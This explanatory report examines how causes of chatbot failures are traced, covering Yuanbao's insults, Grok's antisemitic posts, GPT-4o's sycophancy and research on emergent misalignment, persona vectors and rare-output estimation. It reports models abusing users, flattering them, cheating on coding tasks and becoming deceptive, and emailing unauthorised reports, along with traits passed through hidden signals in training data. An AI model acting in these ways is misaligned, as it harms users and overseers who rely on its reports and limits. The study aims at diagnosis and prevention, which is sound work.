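The second incident took place on 16 February, the eve of the Chinese New Year. 聯合新聞網's *騰訊AI再罵人！男設計拜年圖片 5次修改不滿意被嗆「你X個X」* has the most detailed account. A man in Xi'an surnamed Xiang, who says he is a lawyer, uploaded a photograph of himself and asked Yuanbao for a greeting picture that suited his profession and that he could post online. He gave it about five instructions in all. The early pictures were disappointing but harmless, with a caption wishing people a happy new year and a smooth career.

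Then Yuanbao gave him a wild, frizzy hairstyle. Xiang wrote back, roughly, "What the hell is this design?" The next picture kept the hairstyle but replaced the greeting with a four-character obscenity about the reader's mother. He said he was both angry and amused. A friend joked that a human posing as an AI had made the last picture.

Xiang maintained that he had used no banned or leading language. His last message was mildly rude, and according to 自由時報's *其實是真人？疑不滿要求太多 中國AI突飆罵用戶「你媽個B」！* (2026), he had also called the picture ugly. Jianghan reported writing nothing of the sort. Xiang's complaint is therefore an obvious candidate for the trigger in February, but there is no such obvious candidate in January.

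Several revisions and a cross remark probably weren't enough by themselves to cause the insult. Tencent was running a promotion worth about 1 billion yuan over the holiday, and Yuanbao reached the top of the app store's download ranking, according to the South Korean reporter 김 (2026), in *中텐센트 AI, 작업수정 5차례 지시했더니 “개XX” 욕설 내놔*. Many people must have been making greeting pictures that week, and many of them must have complained about the results. If such exchanges usually led to an obscenity, more of these pictures should have surfaced. Having so many new users also makes chance a better explanation than it would have been in a quiet week.

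Unlike with the January text, it is unclear which part of the system produced the insult in the picture. In many chatbots, a language model turns the user's request into written instructions, and a separate image model draws the picture from them, including any lettering. If Yuanbao works this way, the obscenity may already have been in the instructions. That seems more likely than an error in the image model, since image models that go wrong by themselves tend to produce malformed characters, and these four made a complete and well-known curse. Tencent could check by reading the stored instructions. If they still contained the New Year greeting, the fault was in the image model.

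### How the two explanations differ

Tencent apologised to Xiang on 24 February, again in a comment. 김 reports that Xiang objected to this because he couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written the comment. In January, the public had similar doubts about the chatbot's replies, suspecting that people had written them.

etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】騰訊元寶致歉拜年海報現「粗口」* (2026), from a Hong Kong financial news agency, prints both of Tencent's explanations, which makes them easy to compare.

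| | January, code | February, greeting picture |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | Ruled out after a check of the logs | Not mentioned |
| The user's part | None | Not mentioned |
| Cause | Low-probability abnormal output | Abnormal output while the model processed the context of a multi-turn dialogue |
| Remedy | Investigation and optimisation under way | Problem "urgently corrected", experience optimised |

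The February statement is more informative because it specifies a condition. It suggests that Xiang would not have received the obscenity if he had put all his wishes into a single message, which Tencent could test by sending such a message. But the condition is extremely broad, because every conversation becomes a multi-turn dialogue with the user's second message, and a language model processes the context each time it replies.

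The statement also fits two different faults. The software may have put the context together wrongly, for instance by dropping some of Xiang's messages or including text that didn't belong there. Or the model may have received the right context and responded badly, perhaps by answering an annoyed customer as an annoyed designer would. An ordinary software repair would fix the first fault, while the second would need more training or a better filter. Tencent said it had corrected the problem within days, which would fit a software repair or a new filter better than retraining, but it didn't say what it had changed.

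The February explanation fits the January incident fairly well, although Tencent never applied it there. Jianghan had also been asking for one change after another, and Yuanbao complained about that. If long series of revisions make Yuanbao more likely to insult people, the user's actions contributed to the January outburst after all, though the user was not at fault.

There are good reasons to doubt that the two incidents had the same cause, however. Yuanbao may use different models to write code and draw pictures, and the user in January could have been talking to DeepSeek's model rather than Tencent's. Both incidents involved repeated revision, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause because most long sessions with a chatbot consist of repeated revision. After the January story, the press may also have been more likely to report a second insult from Yuanbao than a first insult from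 another app.

A shared cause would have to be in something both tasks used, such as the software that assembles the context, the system prompt or the filter. Tencent had promised in January to work on preventing similar incidents. If the cause was the same, that work either failed or didn't extend to pictures; otherwise, it may have succeeded but been irrelevant to Xiang's case.

The filter missed both insults, possibly for different reasons. A filter for coding help can't simply block "sb", the abbreviation for "idiot" that Yuanbao used, because programmers often use it as a variable name. In February the obscenity was part of a picture, where a text-only filter wouldn't detect it.

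### Outside explanations

Experts have said very little about the cause. *Tencent apologizes for rude AI* (Li, 2026) cites an unnamed industry analyst who speculated that the training data was contaminated and that the model had picked up offensive language from programmers' notes. Those notes are a plausible source for the tone of the January replies, but as with Gemini's self-abuse, rival models presumably learned from similar text. The theory is an even weaker explanation for the incident with a lawyer's greeting card.

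After the February incident, people in the industry described a general problem of models misreading context or reflecting emotion inappropriately, according to 박's Korean business newspaper article, *새해 인사 대신 욕설"…中 생성형 AI, 욕설 이미지 생성 논란*. Reflected emotion could explain Xiang's case, since he had just expressed emotion, but it could explain Jianghan's only if the requests were more irritable than the user remembered or admitted.

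Another possibility is that Tencent made Yuanbao write too much like a person. The chatty style that people noticed in December may have come from training or instructions that favoured casual, emotional language, which may also have made the model more likely to write as people do when they lose patience. Comparing the same long coding session with and without the friendly style could test this directly, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It also isn't known whether the replies on social platforms and those inside the app came from the same model with the same instructions.

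As of October 2026, searches in Chinese and English had found no technical account of either incident from Tencent and no independent attempt to reproduce them. The OECD entry *Tencent Yuanbao AI Outputs Insulting Language to User During Image Generation* (2026) just repeats that the cause was a "model anomaly". *腾讯元宝*, a page of Yuanbao headlines on the Chinese technology site DoNews, lists Tencent's February apology, followed only by product news and company results. The later items include the April release of a new Hunyuan model, which Tencent has put into several products, so Yuanbao may no longer run on the models that produced the insults. Jianghan deleted the original post within three days, so outsiders trying to repeat the session would have to work from copies of the screenshots and the video.

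No regulatory action over the insults has come to light either, although the Cyberspace Administration of China had published draft rules for human-like AI services on 27 December 2025, a week before Jianghan's post. Li reports that the draft required providers to make sure their models don't generate content that insults or defames people, and to set up systems for reviewing their algorithms. The South China Morning Post reports that rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026, five months after Xiang received his greeting.

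## How causes were found in other chatbot failures

Developers have published the causes of some chatbot failures and at least outlined how they found them. ChatGPT's nonsense text of February 2024 came from the software that runs the model, and Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 came at least partly from instructions added to its context. OpenAI traced its models' use of goblin metaphors to training. The metaphors were harmless, but OpenAI's account of them is the most detailed of the three.

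### ChatGPT's nonsense text, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing invented words and unfinished sentences, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. New York time and reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), posted about a day after the failure, attributes it to an optimisation the company had introduced on the day of the failure. Inference kernels, the programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics processors, gave incorrect results in certain hardware configurations, which led the model to pick the wrong tokens.

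OpenAI rolled out a fix and confirmed that the problem was over. Its status page says ChatGPT returned to normal about eight hours after the first notice, whereas Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses* gives a time about nine hours later. The company didn't say how many users had received nonsense. It also published no measurements, so outsiders can't verify its claim that the kernels were responsible. The timing supports that claim, though, since the nonsense appeared on the day of the change and stopped after the fix.

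The Inquirer's 23 February story reported that OpenAI had not explained what went wrong, although the explanation was already on the status page. A press report that a failure is unexplained can be out of date when it appears, so it is poor evidence that no explanation exists.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

xAI dated the start of Grok's trouble to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when an update went live in the code that prepares posts on X for the chatbot. The company noticed bad replies the next morning. Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and it gave users advice on breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota. xAI stopped Grok's replies on X that evening, after the update had been live for 16 hours, and published its explanation four days after the update.

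According to Engadget, xAI found that the Grok update had reintroduced old instructions, and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find which lines were responsible. An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. xAI blamed three lines. One encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and turned the replies back on.

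xAI never said how many people saw the posts or how many there were. Stancil spoke of "hundreds and hundreds" about him alone, as Saeedy (2025), in *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, reports. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. A toxicity classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, and found no threats and no attacks on anyone's identity. This can't be a fair picture of 8 July. X may have deleted the worst posts before the researchers collected the data, and they call their rate a lower bound for that reason.

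The three instructions are a plausible cause, but several facts complicate that explanation. xAI had been publishing Grok's instructions since May, after Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" and the company blamed an unauthorised change. Saeedy could therefore check the public record, which showed that xAI had added another line on 6 July, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line on the evening of 8 July. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had pointed to this public change before the company published its explanation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* conflates the two sets of instructions.

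Because xAI reversed both changes at about the same time, Grok's recovery doesn't show which of them mattered. The company's experiments could have separated their effects, but it published no rates. The old instructions seem the more likely cause because the worst posts came within hours of their return and about two days after the public change.

The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified", according to *TechCrunch*'s report *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025). He objected that one of the most widely shared antisemitic threads contained no bigotry before Grok added it, and that users had argued against Grok without success. His example is good evidence against the idea that Grok only echoed extremists, but weaker evidence against the whole explanation, since the line about giving offence could have affected Grok's replies even in a thread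 with no bigotry to echo.

xAI had said that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model", but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that "too much garbage" was entering at the level of the foundation model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces his post. The two statements can both be true if the instructions triggered the replies and the training supplied the material. Migliarini and colleagues found a similar tendency in the 366 flagged replies. Grok was mostly abusive after users asked it to play a character or took a hostile tone themselves, and one of the insults they print dates from March, long before the update.

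A smaller fault followed in Grok 4, the model released that week. It had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts and answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and its fix, a change to the model's instructions. Few people ask a chatbot its surname, but anyone could have repeated the question, and the search results were an obvious place for investigators to look.

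### Two faults in training

The goblins took much longer to trace. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began counting its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed some mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

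With GPT-5.4 the numbers rose again. OpenAI then found that the word was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. The prompt might have been the whole explanation, so the company looked at training as well. During reinforcement learning a model writes several answers to the same task, and a reward signal scores them. For each dataset $d$, OpenAI could compare the average reward $r$ for answers with and without creature words:

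$$u_d = E[r \mid \text{creature word}] - E[r \mid \text{no creature word}]$$

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave a positive difference in 76.2% of the datasets.

This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI measured how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion either way. A search of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 (fine-tuning is further training on selected examples) found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Apparently some of the model's own answers had become training examples for later versions, which spread the habit beyond the personality in which OpenAI had rewarded it.

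OpenAI published these findings on 29 April 2026, more than five months after the first count, and gave no number of users. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but that removed a prompt and left the trained habit in place. GPT-5.5, which never had the personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool. It says it has also removed the reward and filtered the training data. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good, but the report has no results from a model trained after those changes.

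By contrast, OpenAI quickly reversed GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but the cause was uncertain. The company finished rolling out an update to the model on 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT then began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

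Restoring the earlier version ended the update's effects, but it reversed all the changes at once. The update had changed how OpenAI used feedback from users, the model's memory and newer data. OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a broader "early assessment" that several changes had together weakened the reward that had been holding flattery in check. One possible cause was the use of thumbs-up ratings from users, since people often prefer agreement. OpenAI did not publish tests of each change by itself. It also did not say how many people were affected, although the update went to ChatGPT's users generally.

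OpenAI's checks before release had missed the problem. The automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had good results, and none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results.

### Methods and the access they need

These investigations used ordinary methods of elimination, and a developer could apply the same methods to a threat or an insult.

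Replaying a logged conversation, as Google could have done with Reddy's, requires the full context and the original model. If the fault is in the hardware or software that runs the model, engineers also have to reproduce that setup. A prompt that led to nonsense on one of the faulty configurations in February 2024 could have worked normally on another configuration.

Engineers can test which parts of the input mattered by removing them, as xAI did with Grok's instructions, but removing one line at a time can mislead. Suppose either of two instructions is enough to produce hateful replies 2% of the time, and having both adds nothing. Removing either one leaves the rate at 2%, so both appear harmless, although removing both would stop the hateful replies. This was a real risk with Grok, because its public line about politically incorrect claims was similar to the old line about offending people.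 Engineers can avoid the mistake by testing every combination of lines, but while three lines have only eight combinations, a long system prompt has far too many to test.

Investigators can compare model versions to find when a behaviour appeared. This works best when the versions differ in only one respect. OpenAI came close to this in its goblin investigation by following the same model through training with and without a single prompt. The restored version of GPT-4o differed from the faulty one in several ways, so comparing them could only narrow the search to the update.

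Searching training data is easy when the behaviour has a distinctive word. A threat usually doesn't, and the examples that contributed most to it may contain no threats at all. In principle, the influence of a training example $z$ on a reply is

$$I(z) = \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{trained with } z) - \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{trained without } z)$$

Retraining a large model once for every example would be far too expensive, so researchers have to estimate this quantity. Reading the suspicious examples may not help either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made a version of GPT-4.1 hostile, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 187, the section number for murder in California's penal code. Training another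 model on the remaining sequences could still make it hostile, even though a search of that data for abuse would have found only numbers.

Reading activations means recording the numbers a model computes while it processes text and comparing them across conditions. This can reveal a change that hasn't yet affected many replies, but researchers first have to work out what the numbers represent.

| Method | Access it needs | Use by outsiders |
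|---|---|---|
| Replay | The complete input, the exact model and the software that ran it | Only roughly, through a public API |
| Removing parts of the context | The hidden instructions and any fetched text | Possible if the company publishes them |
| Comparing versions | Older versions and a record of what changed | Possible while the company still offers the older versions |
| Searching training data | The data, and for estimates of influence usually the model too | Rarely possible for commercial chatbots |
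| Reading activations | The model's internal values | Possible for models that anyone can download |

### Hostility that spreads from narrow training

Training can make a model hostile on subjects that the training examples never mention. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) credits Betley and colleagues with discovering this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational caused the effect. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the flaws.

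Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested eight more subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave the copies 44 prompts that might bring out harmful replies. Using a stricter grader than Betley's, they counted replies that showed malicious intentions or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. The copies trained on correct answers stayed harmless, while those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. For example, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly greater effect than obviously wrong ones.

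Rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning had the same effect. This result is more relevant to commercial training because a reward carries much less information than a set of written examples. One of OpenAI's reasoning models mentioned having a "bad boy" persona in the intermediate steps it wrote before answering.

But the effect was weaker in more realistic conditions. When a model learned to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive without becoming broadly hostile. Fine-tuning on data written by people made a model broadly misaligned only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So a company could create a hostile character by accident, but the experiments don't show that this happens easily in normal development.

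To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning, then tested the effect of strengthening each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Ten had especially strong effects. Strengthening the most important one, which they labelled the "toxic persona", could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it could make the fine-tuned copies less misaligned.

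The original model therefore already had something like a hostile character available. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for another model. A small set of internal directions shared across unrelated subjects existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced it, and adding them more strongly produced more of it. The experiments covered one model at one size. They didn't test an earlier version trained only to predict text, so they can't show whether the directions came from that first stage or from training as an assistant.

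Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned model on 200 harmless examples, which completely suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that no direct edit of the weights after training removed the disposition. More training may work where editing fails, but the studies used different models, so the comparison is uncertain.

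### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a trait, such as cruelty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines it as a difference between two averages. Researchers get the model to write some replies with the trait and others without it, record its activations $h$, and compute

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait})$$

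They can then monitor new replies by measuring how far the activations point along $v$. They can also change the trait without retraining the model by adding $\alpha v$ to the activations while it writes. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

The Assistant Axis, the measure that fell when a simulated user talked about depression, applies this idea to the assistant character as a whole. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found it by asking three downloadable models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. Each role had five system prompts and 240 questions, giving 1,200 replies per role. The axis runs from the average of the roles to the model's normal assistant behaviour. In all three models, the largest difference between roles was roughly how much they resembled an assistant, and the correlation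 between any two models on that dimension was above 0.92.

The base version of Gemma 2, which had only learned to predict text, had nearly the same set of dimensions. This suggests that assistant training selects a character from an existing range. However, the researchers tested the base model on replies written by the assistant version, so it was processing text in those roles rather than generating it.

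In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted away from its assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The models stayed in character during coding and other well-defined tasks. Drift could therefore plausibly explain Copilot's reply to Fraser, but it fits Gemini's quiz on ageing and Yuanbao's argument over emoji code poorly. If Gemini and Yuanbao did drift, something other than the kind of task probably caused it.

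This research measures tendencies over many replies and, like testing before release, can easily miss a very rare reply. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sampled 400 answers for each condition, 50 per question. If one answer in a thousand is hostile, a sample of that size will contain no hostile answers about two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature sometimes revealed misalignment before the sampled replies did, so examining activations might help with rare failures. However, their study looked for the broad effects of a known kind of training.

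A reading from a single alarming reply would also be hard to interpret, because a feature associated with insults will probably be active while a model writes an insult, whatever started it. The activations just before the first hostile word would be more useful. If the feature was already strong there, engineers could look for the part of the context that had strengthened it. If it wasn't, an unlucky random choice of word would be a more plausible cause. Nobody has published such readings for the replies in the four episodes.

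Emergent misalignment would also be an odd explanation for one outburst in an otherwise normal chatbot. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to varied questions from the start, so a commercial chatbot with the same fault should have alarmed many users.

### Dated changes and repeated replies

The nonsense, the Grok posts and the flattery each followed a change that the company could date, and each appeared in many conversations. Together these facts make a cause much easier to find. Suppose engineers examine a month of steady traffic with a software change exactly halfway through. If the change had no effect, each of $k$ independent bad replies is equally likely to fall before or after it, so

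$$P(\text{all } k \text{ after the change}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

The chance is about one in a thousand with ten bad replies but one half with only one, so the date of a single reply provides almost no evidence. A reply that came an hour after the change would look more suspicious, but large companies alter their services so often that something has usually changed recently.

Investigators can trace a failure without linking it to a dated change. OpenAI said the goblin habit had grown gradually, unlike faults that point back to a specific change. It could still trace the habit because the word appeared often enough to count, and the counts differed between personalities. Grok's surname answer could be traced without many cases or a software change, because asking the same question could reproduce it. Faults that are hard to count or repeat are less likely to have a published cause,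 so this comparison probably makes tracing look easier than it is.

No known change to Gemini preceded its message to the student, and the message is not known to have recurred under the original conditions. The SupremacyAGI replies and Gemini's loops are more like the failures that were traced, because users encountered them repeatedly and developers could count the cases.

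## Telling a chance reply from a rare trigger

Google called the message to Reddy an isolated incident, and Tencent called Yuanbao's insults a low-probability output. Both phrases describe how rare such outputs are across a whole service, but not how likely each one was in the conversation where it appeared.

### Two meanings of "isolated"

An alarming reply can be an isolated case either because it occurred by chance or because very few conversations contain its trigger. A company could easily confuse the two, as an invented example shows.

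Suppose a chatbot sends a billion replies. Nearly all of them carry a 1 in a billion risk of being alarming, so together they produce about one alarming output. But 10,000 of the replies come in conversations that contain a rare trigger, which raises the risk to 1%. Those produce about 100:

$$\underbrace{10^9 \times 10^{-9}}_{\text{no trigger}} + \underbrace{10^4 \times 10^{-2}}_{\text{trigger}} = 1 + 100 = 101$$

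The overall rate is about 1 in 10 million, which the company could truthfully call very rare. Yet 99% of the alarming outputs have a systematic cause. A uniform risk of 1 in 10 million would have produced about the same total by chance alone.

Most people who meet the trigger notice nothing, because 99 out of 100 get an ordinary reply. A user who gets the abusive reply and tries again will almost certainly get a polite one, and may decide the first was a fluke. Testing ordinary traffic wouldn't help much either, because a random sample of a million conversations would include only about ten with the trigger, and the chance that any of those ten produced the abusive reply would be about one in ten.

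### Replaying the conversation

The main test is to replay the original conversation many times and count how often the reply comes back. Suppose the original conversation contained a trigger that produces an alarming reply 5% of the time. The probability of seeing none in 100 replays is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. If the original reply was a 1 in 100 million accident, 100 clean replays are nearly certain. The clean result is therefore about 170 times as likely under chance as under that trigger. A single recurrence would be far stronger evidence in the other direction, because an accident that improbable has only a one in a million chance of turning up again in 100 tries.

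A weaker trigger is harder to exclude. In the billion-reply example, an investigator who picks one of the 101 alarming outputs should start out 99% sure that it came from the trigger. If the trigger produces an alarming output only 1% of the time, 100 replays will all be clean 37% of the time, so the investigator should still be about 97% sure after seeing that result. After 1,000 clean replays, the probability falls to about 0.4%.

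A simple rule gives the rate that a clean result can exclude. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean replays is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean replays, one can say with 95% confidence that the rate for that conversation is below about $3/n$, which is 3% after 100 replays and 0.3% after 1,000. Getting the limit down to 1 in a billion would take 3 billion replays. So replays can rule out a strong trigger, but no practical number of them can prove that a reply was as improbable as a company says.

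Investigators also have to decide what counts as a recurrence before they start, since a model that repeats the hostility will rarely repeat the exact words. With thousands of replies to read, they will probably use another model as the judge, and judges make mistakes. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of strange model behaviour, reports that its first judge for self-harm flagged advice to put ice on the skin. If a judge wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, 10,000 replays will produce about ten false recurrences, so a person needs to read the flagged replies.

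### What a valid replay needs

Clean replays are evidence only if they recreate the original conditions. At a minimum, investigators need to match:

- The model version. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a small open model that refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts, then complied in 1 of 100 after a further stage of training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, warns that companies can swap models or change system prompts quickly and without telling users.
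- The system prompt and everything else the software adds, such as search results.
- The sampling settings. A replay with the randomness turned off tends to give the model's favourite answer every time, which reveals almost nothing about an answer it gives 5% of the time.
- The state of the account, including saved memories, custom instructions and any test group the user belonged to. A reply in the forum thread *Any need for a tester and challenger for AI models?* adds that a service may summarise long conversations or route requests between models.
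- The exact characters of every message, including spaces and line breaks, and all the earlier turns.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sampling settings matter by sending 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any trick to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With normal randomness and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These requests asked for harmful content, so the answers aren't alarming outputs in the usual sense, but replaying a conversation once could similarly fail to reproduce an insult that the model gives only occasionally.

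A replay needs to include all the earlier turns. *LearnLM Becomes Toxic If Its Previous Responses Are Edited to Be Toxic* describes a conversation in which a user kept rewriting the model's replies as insults. The model apologised after each of the first two inserted insults and wrote one itself only after the third, so a replay of a shortened version might have produced another apology.

In the forum report about Gemini 3 Flash, the user found the trailing space only by checking whether two versions of the prompt were the same "down to the byte". The space may not fully explain the missing objects, because according to *Trailing space deterministic, comfirmed A/B test*, the earlier runs went through a console and the later ones apparently through a coding tool, which could have changed other things. In 20 follow-up runs the fault appeared once, while the user was sending a request every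 five seconds. The user then waited a minute between requests and saw no faults in 15 runs. This is weak evidence that waiting helped, since a fault with a 5% rate would not appear in 15 runs 46% of the time. This was only one person's test, but it is reason enough to copy spaces exactly.

Replaying conversations can produce a badly wrong estimate, even for a developer with the original model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has a new model write the next reply. OpenAI does this to predict how often the new model will misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", which means using the search tool as a calculator. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was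 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with live traffic. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay setup and the live service, such as in how tools behaved. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

If replays understated a 5% rate of abuse by the same factor of 21, only 0.24% of them would contain abuse, and a set of 100 would contain none 79% of the time. Investigators should therefore check that their setup can reproduce another odd behaviour whose live rate they know before they trust a result that shows no abuse.

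Outsiders can use part of this method. OpenAI found that replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking about as often as it had occurred in real use. This works for a habit that appears in many kinds of conversation, but to investigate an alarming reply to one user, outsiders would still need that user's full context.

### Changing the prompt

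When a reply does recur, the next step is to change one feature of the conversation at a time and see which changes affect how often it appears. Detecting a drop from 5% to 1%, for example, takes about 280 replays of each version, and even then a real drop of that size would go undetected one time in five.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* applies this method to a model that reported wrongdoing by email without permission. When the investigators varied only the recipient, the model sent a report in 88% of runs for a company's board, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it clearly lowered the rate once the investigators had removed several stronger motives from the scenario. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. As with Grok's overlapping instructions, testing each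 feature separately could have missed a real cause.

Rewording the prompt is also worth trying after a clean replay, because a slightly different wording may be much riskier. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. They estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time when asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

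That is the riskiest of the 25 rewordings, so a typical one has a smaller effect. The one-in-a-million figure is also an indirect estimate that 10,000 samples couldn't confirm. But when the researchers sampled directly from the riskiest rewordings, harmful answers did appear sooner. A reply that is a fluke for one user's exact wording can therefore be common for another's. A company that replayed only the original message would find nothing, even though other wordings could still produce the reply.

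### Estimating rates too small to count

Replaying a conversation millions of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it gives harmful replies often, collect $k$ replies from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\, \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}$$

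Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if reply $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate is then 1 in 10,000. The method matched direct counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer could use it on a commercial chatbot.

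A method from physics can estimate the probability of rare outputs using only the model's replies. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) gave a tiny model trained on children's stories the same opening about a rhinoceros millions of times, to estimate how often it would produce text that was very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that favours difficult text. A later calculation corrects for that preference. With the same number of generated tokens, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could.

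Many of the hardest texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, much like Gemini's loops, and the model gave them a fairly high probability once they had begun. The study used around a billion tokens for each measurement. At the volume Google has reported, Gemini's users go through that many in a few seconds. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for a large company not to run such a study, although a long conversation with a large model would be harder to study than a short story. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as the output gets closer to the behaviour. A hostility rating would work, but a yes-or-no score for "told the user to die" would have no intermediate values to guide the program's search.

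Both of these methods fix the input and measure how often chance produces a bad reply. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, remove chance from the output and estimate how often a random input would cause a bad reply, so every failure they count has a trigger. They studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by splitting one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event that requires passing nine thresholds, each with a one in ten chance for inputs that passed the one before, has a probability of 1 in a billion, but a program can estimate each step separately.

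The tests covered only very small models, but one observation applies more widely. Existing methods that search through possible inputs often find no trigger for the rarest outputs, and then estimate the probability of those outputs as exactly zero. When a search finds no trigger, it may just have been too weak to find one.

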